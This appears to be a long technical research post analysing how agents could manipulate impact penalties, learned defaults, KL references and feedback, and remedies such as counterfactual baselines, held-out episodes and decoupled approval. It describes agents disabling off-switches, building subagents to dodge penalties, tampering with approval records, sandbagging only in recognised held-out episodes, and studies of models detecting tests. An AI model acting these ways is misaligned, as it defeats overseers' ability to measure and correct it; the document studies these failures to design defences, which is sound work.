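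The stepwise baseline therefore freezes the policy but refreshes the reference point at every step, which restores the agent's influence over its own standard. Whatever the agent has already set in motion counts as normal, so slow effects look small. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and penalise it for changes in its ability to stay on. If it disables the switch at the first step, the penalty is only 1, because after one step of doing nothing it could still have disabled the switch at the next. If the comparison were with the actual shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At their default value of 0.996, that is 250. To address this, they use a model of the environment to simulate several further steps of inaction after each option and compare the results. The version of their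 agent without such a model failed the shutdown test.

Simulated inaction has a gap too. Suppose a robot has to turn on a tap to fill a bucket. In the simulation, the room floods if the robot does nothing afterwards, so the robot is penalized for the flood when it turns the tap on. One step later, the baseline includes the running water, and turning the tap off doesn't reduce the penalty the robot has already received. It may even add a second penalty, since it changes what would otherwise happen. An agent with the inaction baseline would have a reason to turn the tap off.

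### Paying to give up an option

An agent can also lower an impact penalty by restricting which actions it can take, including actions it never intended to take. For example, a robot might have a stepwise penalty on changes in its ability to press a red button. This ability is 1 at the button and is multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9 for each step away. The robot starts six steps from the button, where its ability is about 0.53. Its task takes it within one step of the button and then back out to six steps, and it has no incentive to press the button.

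On the way in, the robot's ability rises from 0.53 to 0.90. Standing still would have left it unchanged at each step, so the undiscounted per-step penalties add up to 0.37. On the way out, the ability falls back to 0.53, adding another 0.37 for a total of 0.74.

Now suppose the robot can throw a switch at the start that permanently prevents it from pressing the button. Its ability drops from 0.53 to zero, so it immediately incurs a penalty of 0.53. It can then move anywhere without further penalty, because no movement changes an ability that is already zero. Throwing the switch lowers its total penalty by about 0.21, so it would accept up to that much extra penalty to do so.

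In ordinary planning, an option that the agent will never use is worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to spend effort removing it. Here the agent wants to restrict its future self, even though that self would never have taken the forbidden action, which makes its preferences inconsistent over time. The restriction only changes the hypothetical actions used to compute the penalty. Including the switch in the description of the world formally removes the inconsistency, but the agent's score still depends on whether the switch is on, which the designer never intended.

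This calculation used the stepwise baseline, but the starting-state and inaction baselines have the same weakness. Both compare the actual robot with one that stayed where it began, so the penalty at every step is the gap between 0.53 and the actual robot's ability. The best restriction is then a partial one that ensures the robot always needs at least six steps to press the button, which keeps its ability at 0.53 and its penalty at zero throughout. Although the designer has completely frozen the baseline, the agent can still reduce the gap by changing the robot's actual ability.

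### Leaving the work to a second agent

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes a more serious weakness of the stepwise baseline, which arises if the agent can build another agent. At each step, the penalty measures the distance between the actual state and the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Suppose the agent builds a subagent that pursues the same reward, and from then on does nothing. In a deterministic world, the actual and baseline states are then identical at every step, so the penalty is zero under any measure of distance. The subagent can change the world in any way that leaves the original agent able to keep doing nothing.

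The inaction baseline is a world in which the agent never acted and the subagent never existed, so nothing the agent does can change it. Whether this is enough depends on the measure. A measure that tracks facts about the world, such as the expected values of a long list of variables, counts changes whether the agent or the subagent made them. The post calls such a measure non-indexical. The measure used by Turner and colleagues is indexical because it concerns what this particular agent could achieve, and a subagent's growing abilities aren't the agent's own.

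In the discussion below the post, one commenter objected that nobody should use the stepwise baseline without simulated inaction. With simulated inaction, the agent would compare "build the subagent, then do nothing" with "do nothing", and would be penalized for whatever the subagent was going to do. The designer could choose the auxiliary goals so that any subagent would achieve at least one of them. A reply pointed out that the penalty the subagent triggers must exceed the penalty for the useful, safe actions that the designer wants to permit, and that a capable subagent can control its effects very precisely to keep the penalty low.

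The commenter also conceded that an agent could prefer the subagent for a different reason. On a winding road, the stepwise baseline with simulated inaction penalizes a driver for every turn of the wheel, since the car would crash without it. Building a subagent replaces all these penalties with a single comparison, made when the subagent is built. In effect, the agent replaces a baseline that updates at every step with a frozen one, and even with the repair it keeps some control over when the freeze happens.

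### Refreshing the reference of a KL penalty

Refreshing the reference n times is equivalent to dividing β by n, provided that each round of training reaches its optimum. This follows from the objective, which for a given prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\left[\, r(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} \right].$$

The policy that maximises it, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, state, is

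$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r and put the result into the objective. Everything collapses to

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at π*.

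A refresh makes π* the new reference, so after n refreshes β/n has taken the place of β:

$$\pi_n(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{n\, r(x)/\beta}.$$

In an example with β = 1, one response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, and the only other response has a reward of 0. Each refresh multiplies the odds of the rewarded response by e, about 2.72.

| Refreshes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
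|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the reference | 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 16.9% | 35.5% | 60.0% | 99.6% |

If the original reference had stayed in place, the response would never have gone above 2.7%. The learner never had an incentive to move the reference, because each round treats it as a constant, but the default still ended up far from where it began. A reviewer who looked only for manipulation would miss this change.

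The schedule does, though, give a learner that looks beyond the current round an incentive to move the reference. Suppose the learner chooses its round 1 policy to maximise its total score over two rounds, knowing that this policy will be the reference in round 2. Its best choice is then to give the rewarded response a probability of about 10.5% in round 1, rather than the 2.7% that a short-sighted learner would choose. It scores −0.052 in round 1 and 0.166 in round 2, for a total of 0.114. The short-sighted learner scores 0.017 and 0.045, for a total of 0.062. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to move the reference is present, but training one round at a time hides it. With a frozen reference, the best choice is 2.7% in both rounds, however far ahead the learner looks.

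Many training systems refresh the reference only partially, moving it a fraction a of the way towards the current policy. If they average the log probabilities, each refresh adds a·r/β to the exponent instead of r/β. With a = 0.1, the response needs fifty refreshes to reach 60%. Partial refreshes slow the drift and give engineers more time to notice it, but they don't limit how far it can go.

### Using a fixed and a moving reference together

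Recent work on image generators uses a fixed and a moving reference together. Zhu and colleagues fine-tune a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture, with rewards for including the right objects and rendering legible text. They note that a fixed reference becomes a poor stand-in for the current model as training moves the model away from it. A reference that follows the model too closely lets it drift step by step into exploiting flaws in the reward. They therefore compare the model with a moving reference in the main objective and add a KL penalty towards the original pretrained model. They report fast training with less exploitation of the reward, judged by measures of picture quality that the training did not use.

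Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Anchors Shift the Target*, find another problem with the moving reference. This kind of training uses pictures with above-average scores as targets to copy and moves the model away from pictures with below-average scores. The updates away from pictures can become unstable, so engineers tie the model to a recent copy of itself. But in many methods the tie also affects the updates toward the above-average pictures. In one of them, a picture with a weight of 0.5 and a tie of strength 0.5 moves the model only halfway to the target. In their experiments, this shift in the targets made the pictures worse and the results more sensitive to how often the copy was updated. Their own method uses the copy only for the below-average pictures. Because the copy then doesn't limit long-run drift, they use a frozen pretrained model to do so.

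The KL formula shows why this division of labour works, at least in the ideal case. Let β_f be the penalty coefficient for the frozen reference and β_m the one for the moving reference, and write the policy after k rounds as π_0 reweighted by exp(c_k·r). The best policy in the next round then has

$$c_{k+1} = \frac{1 + \beta_m c_k}{\beta_f + \beta_m}.$$

Starting from zero, c rises towards 1/β_f. With both coefficients at 1, its values are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1, and the rewarded response from the earlier example levels off at 2.7%. The endpoint depends only on the frozen reference, while the moving reference affects how quickly c approaches it. A learner that looked ahead could still gain by shifting the moving reference, but in the long run it would only reach the same endpoint sooner.

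Both papers also show that freezing a model's parameters doesn't fully determine its behaviour. Image generators have a setting called guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt, and the same frozen model behaves quite differently with guidance on or off. Cao and colleagues argue that with guidance off, the penalty ties the trained model to a weak version of the original that nobody would use. They therefore freeze the model together with its usual guidance setting, as Zhu and colleagues do. A language model's sampling temperature and system prompt probably need to be frozen too.

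### Stale defaults and gaps in the record

The longer a default stays frozen, the more it holds back improvement. In the KL example, the frozen reference holds the rewarded response at 2.7% whether the reward comes from a flaw in the scoring or from a real improvement. For the response to reach 60% against the original reference, its advantage would have to be 5 instead of 1. *Scaling Up RL* reset the reference because the penalty had begun to stall training in this way.

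Staleness can also make a filter too weak. A frozen routine that suited last year's tools may do badly with this year's, which makes it easier for a proposal to beat. The agent then benefits from a poor default that it did nothing to cause. In the running example, if new equipment reduces the careful routine's value to 1, x passes the filter, and the loss under model B is the same as if the agent had been sloppy. A designer who freezes the default for safety therefore has to keep checking its value and at some point replace it. If the replacement comes from the agent's recent work, the agent can again influence its own default.

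So a refresh needs evidence that the agent didn't produce. For instance, human staff could redo the routine with the new equipment, or reviewers could compare the trained model with the old reference on tasks they choose before making it the new reference. Such a check is reliable only to the extent that it is independent of the reward, because reviewers who use the same reward model that trained the policy will approve the drift that the formula predicts.

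If the frozen default is a learned imitation of trusted people, it still assigns a small probability to actions those people would never take, a weakness that Cohen and colleagues found. Freezing the default keeps the agent from raising that probability, but it also keeps the imitation from learning to lower it.

More data would increase the penalty only logarithmically. Suppose the trusted person never takes the action, and the imitation estimates its probability by Laplace's rule, as 1/(n + 2) after n occasions on which the person could have taken it and didn't. After 998 occasions the estimate is one in a thousand, and an agent that takes the action with certainty incurs a penalty of β·ln 1000, or about 6.9β. After a million occasions, the penalty is about 13.8β, only twice as large with about a thousand times as much evidence. If the action brings in more reward than that, the agent will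 take it without having influenced the default.

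## Learning the default from episodes the agent does not control

A frozen default becomes outdated, and updating it safely requires evidence that the agent didn't produce. Designers can get a steady supply of such evidence in two ways. In the counterfactual design, the default is whatever the default-learning rule would have learned if a fixed, safe policy had acted in the agent's place. Nobody observes that history, so the designer has to infer it from a model of the world. In the held-out design, the designer reserves a random share of real episodes for training the default. In those episodes, the designer withholds the agent's output, or at least ensures that the agent can't benefit from the result. This design needs no model of the world, but it takes real episodes away from ordinary use, and the reserved episodes have to stay separate from the rest.

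### What a safe policy would have taught

The counterfactual design comes from work on learned reward functions, which have the same weakness as learned defaults. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this weakness with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects this. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

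One of their remedies is to score the agent with the reward function that would have been in place if a fixed policy, π_safe, had chosen all the actions. They analyse it with a twin network, a causal influence diagram that has two copies of most nodes. The agent acts in one copy, producing the actual states, and π_safe acts in the other, producing counterfactual states and a counterfactual reward function. The agent's utility combines the actual states with the counterfactual reward function. No arrow runs from the agent's actions to that reward function, so the agent can't gain by changing it. For example, if π_safe walks to the user and stays there, the counterfactual reward function is the one the user has corrected, so the agent collects diamonds.

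For a default, the twin network splits the old chain in two:

$$\text{agent's routine} \to \text{payoff in period 1}$$

$$\text{routine of } \pi_{\text{safe}} \to \text{counterfactual default} \to \text{verdict on } x \to \text{payoff in period 2}$$

As with a frozen default, the agent gains nothing from sloppy work if π_safe works carefully. But the counterfactual default can also reflect changes in the world. For example, if new equipment arrives and π_safe would have used it, the default includes using it.

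The designer can also take the default's value from the twin world. Unlike a frozen value, this one still responds to events the agent did not cause. If the agent disorganises the workshop, careful work is still worth 3 in the twin world, where the workshop is untouched, and project x still fails. A flood hits both worlds, so the standard drops to 1 and a repair plan worth 2.5 passes. The remaining weakness is that the standard ignores the agent's improvements. If the agent reorganises the workshop so that careful work is worth 5, the standard stays at 3, and a project worth 4 passes even though careful work would now be better.

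Everitt, Hutter and colleagues rely on the assumptions that the reward function does not affect the world directly, carries no information about how the world will develop, and scores states without regard to the reward function itself. A default can easily break the first assumption. If a company publishes the recorded default as its official procedure and customers respond to it, the agent may have a reason to change the record even though its own filter no longer uses it.

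### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two standards for a learning process ρ, which turns the agent's complete history h into probabilities for different reward functions R. The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on which environment μ the agent is in, and the history is just evidence about that:

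$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi).$$

Here η assigns reward functions to environments, and ξ is the agent's prior belief about which environment it is in. The process is unriggable if the agent's policy π makes no difference to the reward function it can expect to end up with:

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h) \;\text{ is the same for every } \pi,$$

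where e_ρ(h) is the average reward function after history h. The same has to hold from every point partway through a history.

Being uninfluenceable is a stronger requirement than being unriggable. If the reward function depends only on the environment, its expected value is the same under every policy, because the possible updates to a belief average out to the present belief. The process is therefore unriggable. But an unriggable process can still be influenced, because the agent can choose which outcome goes with which circumstances without changing the average.

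Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows the answer. Banking is worth 10 and medicine 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, the child picks its own reward function by picking a parent, so the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is a separate coin flip, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents would disagree, no fact about the world determines which career is right.

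A chess example shows the harm this can do. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the reward if its own side loses. The chance of ending up with the reward for a white win is one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

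Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same average reward function after every history. Processes with the same averages lead to the same optimal behaviour, so switching to the counterpart would not stop the chess player from losing on purpose. The counterpart may also need odd reward functions. In the coin-flip version of the child's problem, if both parents would say banker, the reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's.

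The same gap exists for defaults. Suppose a coin flip decides whether x will be available in period 2. The default-learning rule uses a log of careful work if x is available and a log of sloppy work if it isn't, but the agent can swap the logs before the flip. Without the swap, the agent earns 3 in period 2 on either outcome, because careful work beats a sloppy default under both models. With the swap, x passes whenever it is available, and the agent's average under model A rises from 3 to 6. The default is careful half the time with or without the swap, so a reviewer who monitored only its average quality would miss the change.

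Armstrong and colleagues use the same counterfactual construction to make any process uninfluenceable. They give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. This agent can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

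They tested the construction in a grid world based on the child's problem. Under the safe policy, the agent goes to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent continues to give the two reward functions equal weight.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
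|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent already knows the answer but avoids asking, because hearing it would change the agent's reward function. An agent with a lenient provisional default would have a similar reason to delay the episodes that would replace that default.

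### Choosing the safe policy

The counterfactual construction keeps the agent from influencing the standard, but the standard can still be a bad one. If the safe policy in the grid world had gone to the father, his answer would have counted as correct. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, a safe policy that never visited the user would have left the reward for rocks in place. A policy that does nothing is often a poor choice, because a default-learning rule can't learn much from an idle agent. Following the ordinary practice of human staff is probably better, if someone can predict it.

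Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that an agent with this design may also disregard a correction people actually make if nobody would have made it under π_safe. Suppose one of the agent's projects causes an accident, and the staff respond with a stricter routine. The accident doesn't happen in the twin world, so the counterfactual default keeps the old routine. Armstrong and colleagues accept a similar drawback. They say a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance.

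The method also requires an estimate of what π_safe would have led to. The agent can learn this from experience if the mechanism that produces the updates works the same way in the actual world and the twin world. If staff behave differently when the agent is around, it can't reliably infer from watching them how they would behave in the twin world.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the agent may still want to find out what the counterfactual reward function, or default, would have been. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues consider this often desirable, but they give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user as a case where it is not.

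With a pass-or-fail filter, this information can be very valuable to the agent. Suppose the agent thinks the safe policy was equally likely to have led to a careful or a sloppy default. The expected value of the default is then 2, and x, which is worth 2 under model B, just fails the filter. The agent does careful work in period 2 and earns 3. If it could find out which default is right, half the time it would learn that the default is sloppy and earn 9 from x under A, and otherwise it would earn 3. That averages 6, so the agent would give up as much as 3 in expected value to find out. It isn't trying to push its default in either direction, but it might still spy on the staff to learn which default is right.

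### Path-specific objectives

A related remedy leaves the actual default in place and changes only how training computes the agent's return. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies it to any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Training traces an action's effects through the rest of the world as usual, but sets the delicate part to the values it would have had under some baseline behaviour. The agent therefore gets no credit for results it brings about through the delicate part.

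In their barging example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, beside a river, and the person's position is the delicate part of the state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
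| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, for a return of 10. With a path-specific objective that imputes "person on the path" throughout, the short path always earns zero, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1.

The agent still responds to the person's actual position, so it takes the short path if the person has fallen in for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues also tested agents that make a random move 10% of the time and so sometimes barge by accident. They evaluated the agents using a return that deducts 11 for barging. The standard agent scores −1, the path-specific agent 1, and the path-specific agent with random moves 0.9.

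If the default is treated as the delicate part, the remedy has three versions. With a policy baseline, the designer simulates a trusted policy, runs the default-learning rule on the simulated records, and scores the agent as though the result were its default. With a state baseline, the designer doesn't simulate a policy but assumes how the default usually develops, for example that careful work improves slightly every month. In the fixed-state version, the designer scores the agent as though today's default would never change. Farquhar and colleagues count several other remedies as special cases of this one, including counterfactual reward functions, which use a policy baseline, and feedback on independently drawn actions.

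In the running example, if the imputed default is careful, sloppy work again gains the agent nothing, so it works carefully. But the filter still uses the actual default, so if that default becomes sloppy for some other reason, the agent will carry out x, just as the path-specific agent takes the short path after an accident. In the counterfactual design, x would still fail the filter, because that filter uses the counterfactual default.

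Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the default is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove, although one example can disprove it. In their content-recommendation experiment, even random recommendations changed users' preferences somewhat.

The imputed values are also hard to estimate, because experiments alone can't identify a path-specific effect beyond one time step. Suppose the agent's work changes the state of the workshop, which directly affects later payoffs and also affects how people work, and so the later default. The calculation must use the workshop as the agent left it for the direct effect on payoffs, but as the baseline policy would have left it for the effect on the default. A real experiment can't produce both states in the same run with the same chance events,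 but a simulator can run both versions with the same random numbers and combine them. Without a simulator, the designer needs further assumptions or an approximation.

A poor approximation makes the score less accurate, but it doesn't restore the incentive as long as the imputed default doesn't depend on the agent's action. This condition can fail without anyone noticing. For example, if an engineer bases the assumed monthly improvement on last month's logs and the agent produced those logs, the agent can influence the baseline.

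### Answers that nobody reads

The held-out design replaces the simulated history with real episodes. An early version is the counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to keep question-answering systems from gaining through the people who act on their answers. In a small random share of cases, called erasures, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. In all other cases the designer shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

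$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity the oracle has to predict and o is its answer. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², which gives the best expected score to an honest estimate. The oracle does best by stating what F would be if nobody read the answer. If the scoring system is itself safe from manipulation, the oracle earns nothing from the effects of its answer on readers.

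Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see the prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The oracle's error on erased predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was predicting a world without its influence. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published predictions would have done best to answer 10.5, because the company would then have made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

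An automatic system must also be able to score the oracle's answers without anyone using them. This works better for forecasts than for projects. If the designer withholds project x, the project produces no payoff to score, so an agent rewarded only in held-out episodes would have little reason to do projects well.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the design becomes counterfactual again instead of held-out, because the oracle has to work out from its model what would have happened if they hadn't read it.

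### Held-out episodes in the running example

Suppose every episode is either held out or live. A held-out episode contains only routine work, which the default-learning rule records. In a live episode, the agent can carry out x if x passes against the current default, and otherwise does the careful routine.

If the agent itself supplies the held-out routine, sloppy work earns it 1 instead of 3 in each held-out episode. Under model A, it then earns 9 from x instead of 3 in each later live episode. If training scores each episode separately, the agent has no motive to be sloppy, because the loss and the gain fall in different episodes. Optimising over many episodes does favour sloppy work, whether the agent plans that far ahead or an engineer keeps the copies with the highest totals.

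Reserving more episodes is a poor defence. Let q be the share that is held out. Careful work averages 3 per episode, while sloppy work, once it has become the default, averages

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q) \cdot 9 = 9 - 8q.$$

Sloppy work does better unless q, the fraction of work held out, is at least three quarters. With 5% held out, sloppy work averages 8.6 and the alternative averages 3. Holding out three quarters of the work to measure the default would leave the agent only a quarter of it, so there would be little reason to use the agent.

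Having someone else supply the held-out routine is much more effective. If human staff do it, the agent's own routine no longer enters the record, so the agent gains nothing from sloppy work, even over many episodes. The drawback is that people have to do 5% of the work.

Learning the default from held-out episodes works only if nothing carries over from one episode to another. Suppose the agent can give up 2 in a live episode to leave the workshop so disordered that the staff's next held-out record is worth only 1. The agent has then spoiled the default without contributing to the data. Staff might also copy the agent's habits or read notes it left for them. Separate workplaces and a full reset between episodes would help. Scoring each episode separately removes the agent's motive to influence later episodes, but it could still do so by accident.

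Armstrong and O'Rourke identify a less obvious way for influence to get in. If the first oracle's answer is erased, the questioner still lacks an answer and may ask a second oracle. The first oracle can anticipate this, and its best answer is then a prediction for a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. A default would have the same problem if a manager gave the job to another copy of the agent and used the result whenever the lottery withheld the agent's work, because the episode would no longer be free of the agent's influence.

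### Whether agents can recognise a held-out episode

Recognition matters most if the agent supplies the held-out routine. Suppose each live episode also begins with routine work, worth 3 if done carefully and 1 if done sloppily, and 5% of episodes are held out. An agent that can't tell the two kinds of episode apart must do sloppy work in all of them to lower the default's value. It loses 2 per episode and gains an average of 5.7. An agent that recognises held-out episodes can be sloppy only in those, so it loses an average of only 0.1, and a reviewer who inspects its live work will find nothing wrong. Its recognition doesn't have to be perfect. If a fraction s of the held-out records are sloppy and the rule learns the mixture, the default is worth 3 − 2s, so x passes as soon as s exceeds one half.

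Recognition can also distort the default in the other direction. An agent that behaves better when it believes it is being observed will leave a record better than its usual work. This makes the filter stricter, but if the agent also carries out the default, the fallback will be worse than the recorded behavior.

Nobody seems to have measured how well models recognise held-out episodes, but there is much recent work on whether language models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each. They report AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in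 each commercial family scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one without being asked. They acknowledge that this assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

Making artificial tests more realistic helps only to a limited extent. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had models compare simulated safety audits with real transcripts. Models that could not tell the two apart would rank the audit as more realistic half the time, but they did so in only 1–14% of comparisons, depending on the model. The researchers then had the model under test criticise each step of the audit and pick the most realistic version, while the auditing model revised it. This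 raised the range to 6–26%.

Some of this recognition is quite superficial. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models beat chance, with a best AUROC of 0.714. When they varied the prompts' format independently of their purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and some of the stronger models dropped to about chance because they had mostly been recognising the format of a benchmark. However, a model may also register the difference between test prompts and real ones without reporting it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations could separate the two in all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7.

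A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point between the two settings. But Nayan and colleagues found that models that were better at detecting tests were also less resistant to changes in how a request was framed. This was the only significant correlation of the 15 they computed between different measures of test awareness. The evidence about current models is therefore mixed, and few of these tests gave a model anything to gain by behaving differently, whereas baseline manipulation would.

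These figures come from designed tests, whereas a lottery draws held-out episodes from ordinary work, so those episodes should contain far fewer clues. The closest evidence is from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. The models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

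Replayed episodes can still misrepresent an agent's behaviour. Williams and colleagues used replays to predict that GPT-5.4 would engage in a form of cheating they call calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the real one. A rule that learned the default from those replays would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about 21, even if the model did not detect that it was in a replay.

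The most reliable way to prevent recognition is to hold the lottery after the agent has finished, because the agent can't detect a choice that nobody has made yet. This works for output the designer can still withhold, such as a forecast or a draft. It doesn't work for an agent that sends emails or moves stock as it goes, because those actions take effect before the lottery. For such work, the designer has to hold the lottery first and run the reserved episodes in a copy of the environment, where any flaw in the copy could let the agent recognize them.

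## Collecting feedback on actions the agent did not take (decoupled approval)

An agent that sends emails or moves stock has already affected the world by the time a lottery could withhold its work. Decoupled approval lets the agent carry out every action, but trains it on feedback about a separately drawn action. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues designed it for agents that can interfere with how they are scored (*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, 2020). Rohin Shah gives an example in the Alignment Newsletter. An assistant asks its user how satisfied they are, and the answer goes into a file that is later used to train the assistant. Ordinary training then rewards the assistant for overwriting the file with top marks.

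A supervisor could prevent this by rating each proposed action before the agent executes it, when the action can't yet have corrupted anything. But the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval has much the same effect and lets the supervisor answer later. Each step of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Observe the current state, s.
2. Draw two actions independently from the current policy: an action a to execute, and a query k to ask the supervisor about.
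3. Execute a, which takes the world to a new state, s′.
4. Receive the supervisor's approval of k in state s, written δ(s, k), which a may have corrupted on the way.
5. Update the policy on the feedback about k, and learn nothing from a.

Approval is a number for how much the supervisor wants the agent to take an action, with all its later consequences included. Training therefore only has to favour the action with the highest approval at each step, without adding up later scores (a restriction that is also a remedy in its own right). With policy gradients, each update changes the parameters by

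$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \tilde d\, g(k), \qquad g(k) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s),$$

where d̃ is the feedback that actually arrives. The gradient g(k) points in the direction that makes k more likely, so high feedback makes the agent choose k more often. If k were always the same action as a, this would be ordinary policy-gradient training on approval.

### Why a common offset cancels

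Suppose that executing a adds some amount c to the feedback. This offset may depend on the new state s′ but not on the query. The average update is then

$$E\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + E[c_{s'}]\; E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last term splits into a product because a and k are independent draws, and only a affects c. Its second factor is zero:

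$$E\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Raising the feedback for every query by the same amount can't make every action more likely, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. So on average, the agent learns what it would have learned from honest feedback.

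A two-action example shows how decoupled approval differs from ordinary training. The honest action has an approval of 1 and the tampering action has an approval of 0, but executing the tampering action adds 5 to all feedback.

| Executed | Queried | True approval of the query | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 | 1 |
| Honest | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest | 1 | 6 |
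| Tampering | Tampering | 0 | 5 |

Ordinary training produces only the first and last rows, so the agent learns to tamper because tampering gets 5 and the honest action gets 1. Decoupled training produces all four rows. If the agent tampers with probability p, feedback averages 1 + 5p for the honest action and 5p for tampering, so the honest action scores 1 higher on average for any value of p.

The cancellation holds only on average. Whenever the agent tampers, feedback of 5 or 6 strongly reinforces whichever action the agent happened to ask about, and these errors take many steps to balance out. The larger the offset, the more steps this takes.

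Tampering still raises the feedback the agent receives. In this example, an agent that never tampers gets 1 per step, and one that always tampers gets 5. The recorded feedback therefore rewards tampering, although the supervisor's true approval does not. The update keeps the agent from learning this incentive by crediting the feedback only to the action the supervisor was asked about. An engineer who chose among trained copies by their recorded feedback would still favour those that tamper.

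### When tampering favours itself

Now suppose that executing the tampering action adds 5 only to feedback about tampering. Feedback about the honest action is always 1, while feedback about tampering averages 5p, where p is the probability that the agent executes the tampering action. This average exceeds 1 when p is above 0.2. Training therefore makes tampering rarer if p starts below 0.2, but if p starts above 0.2, tampering becomes more common until the agent does little else.

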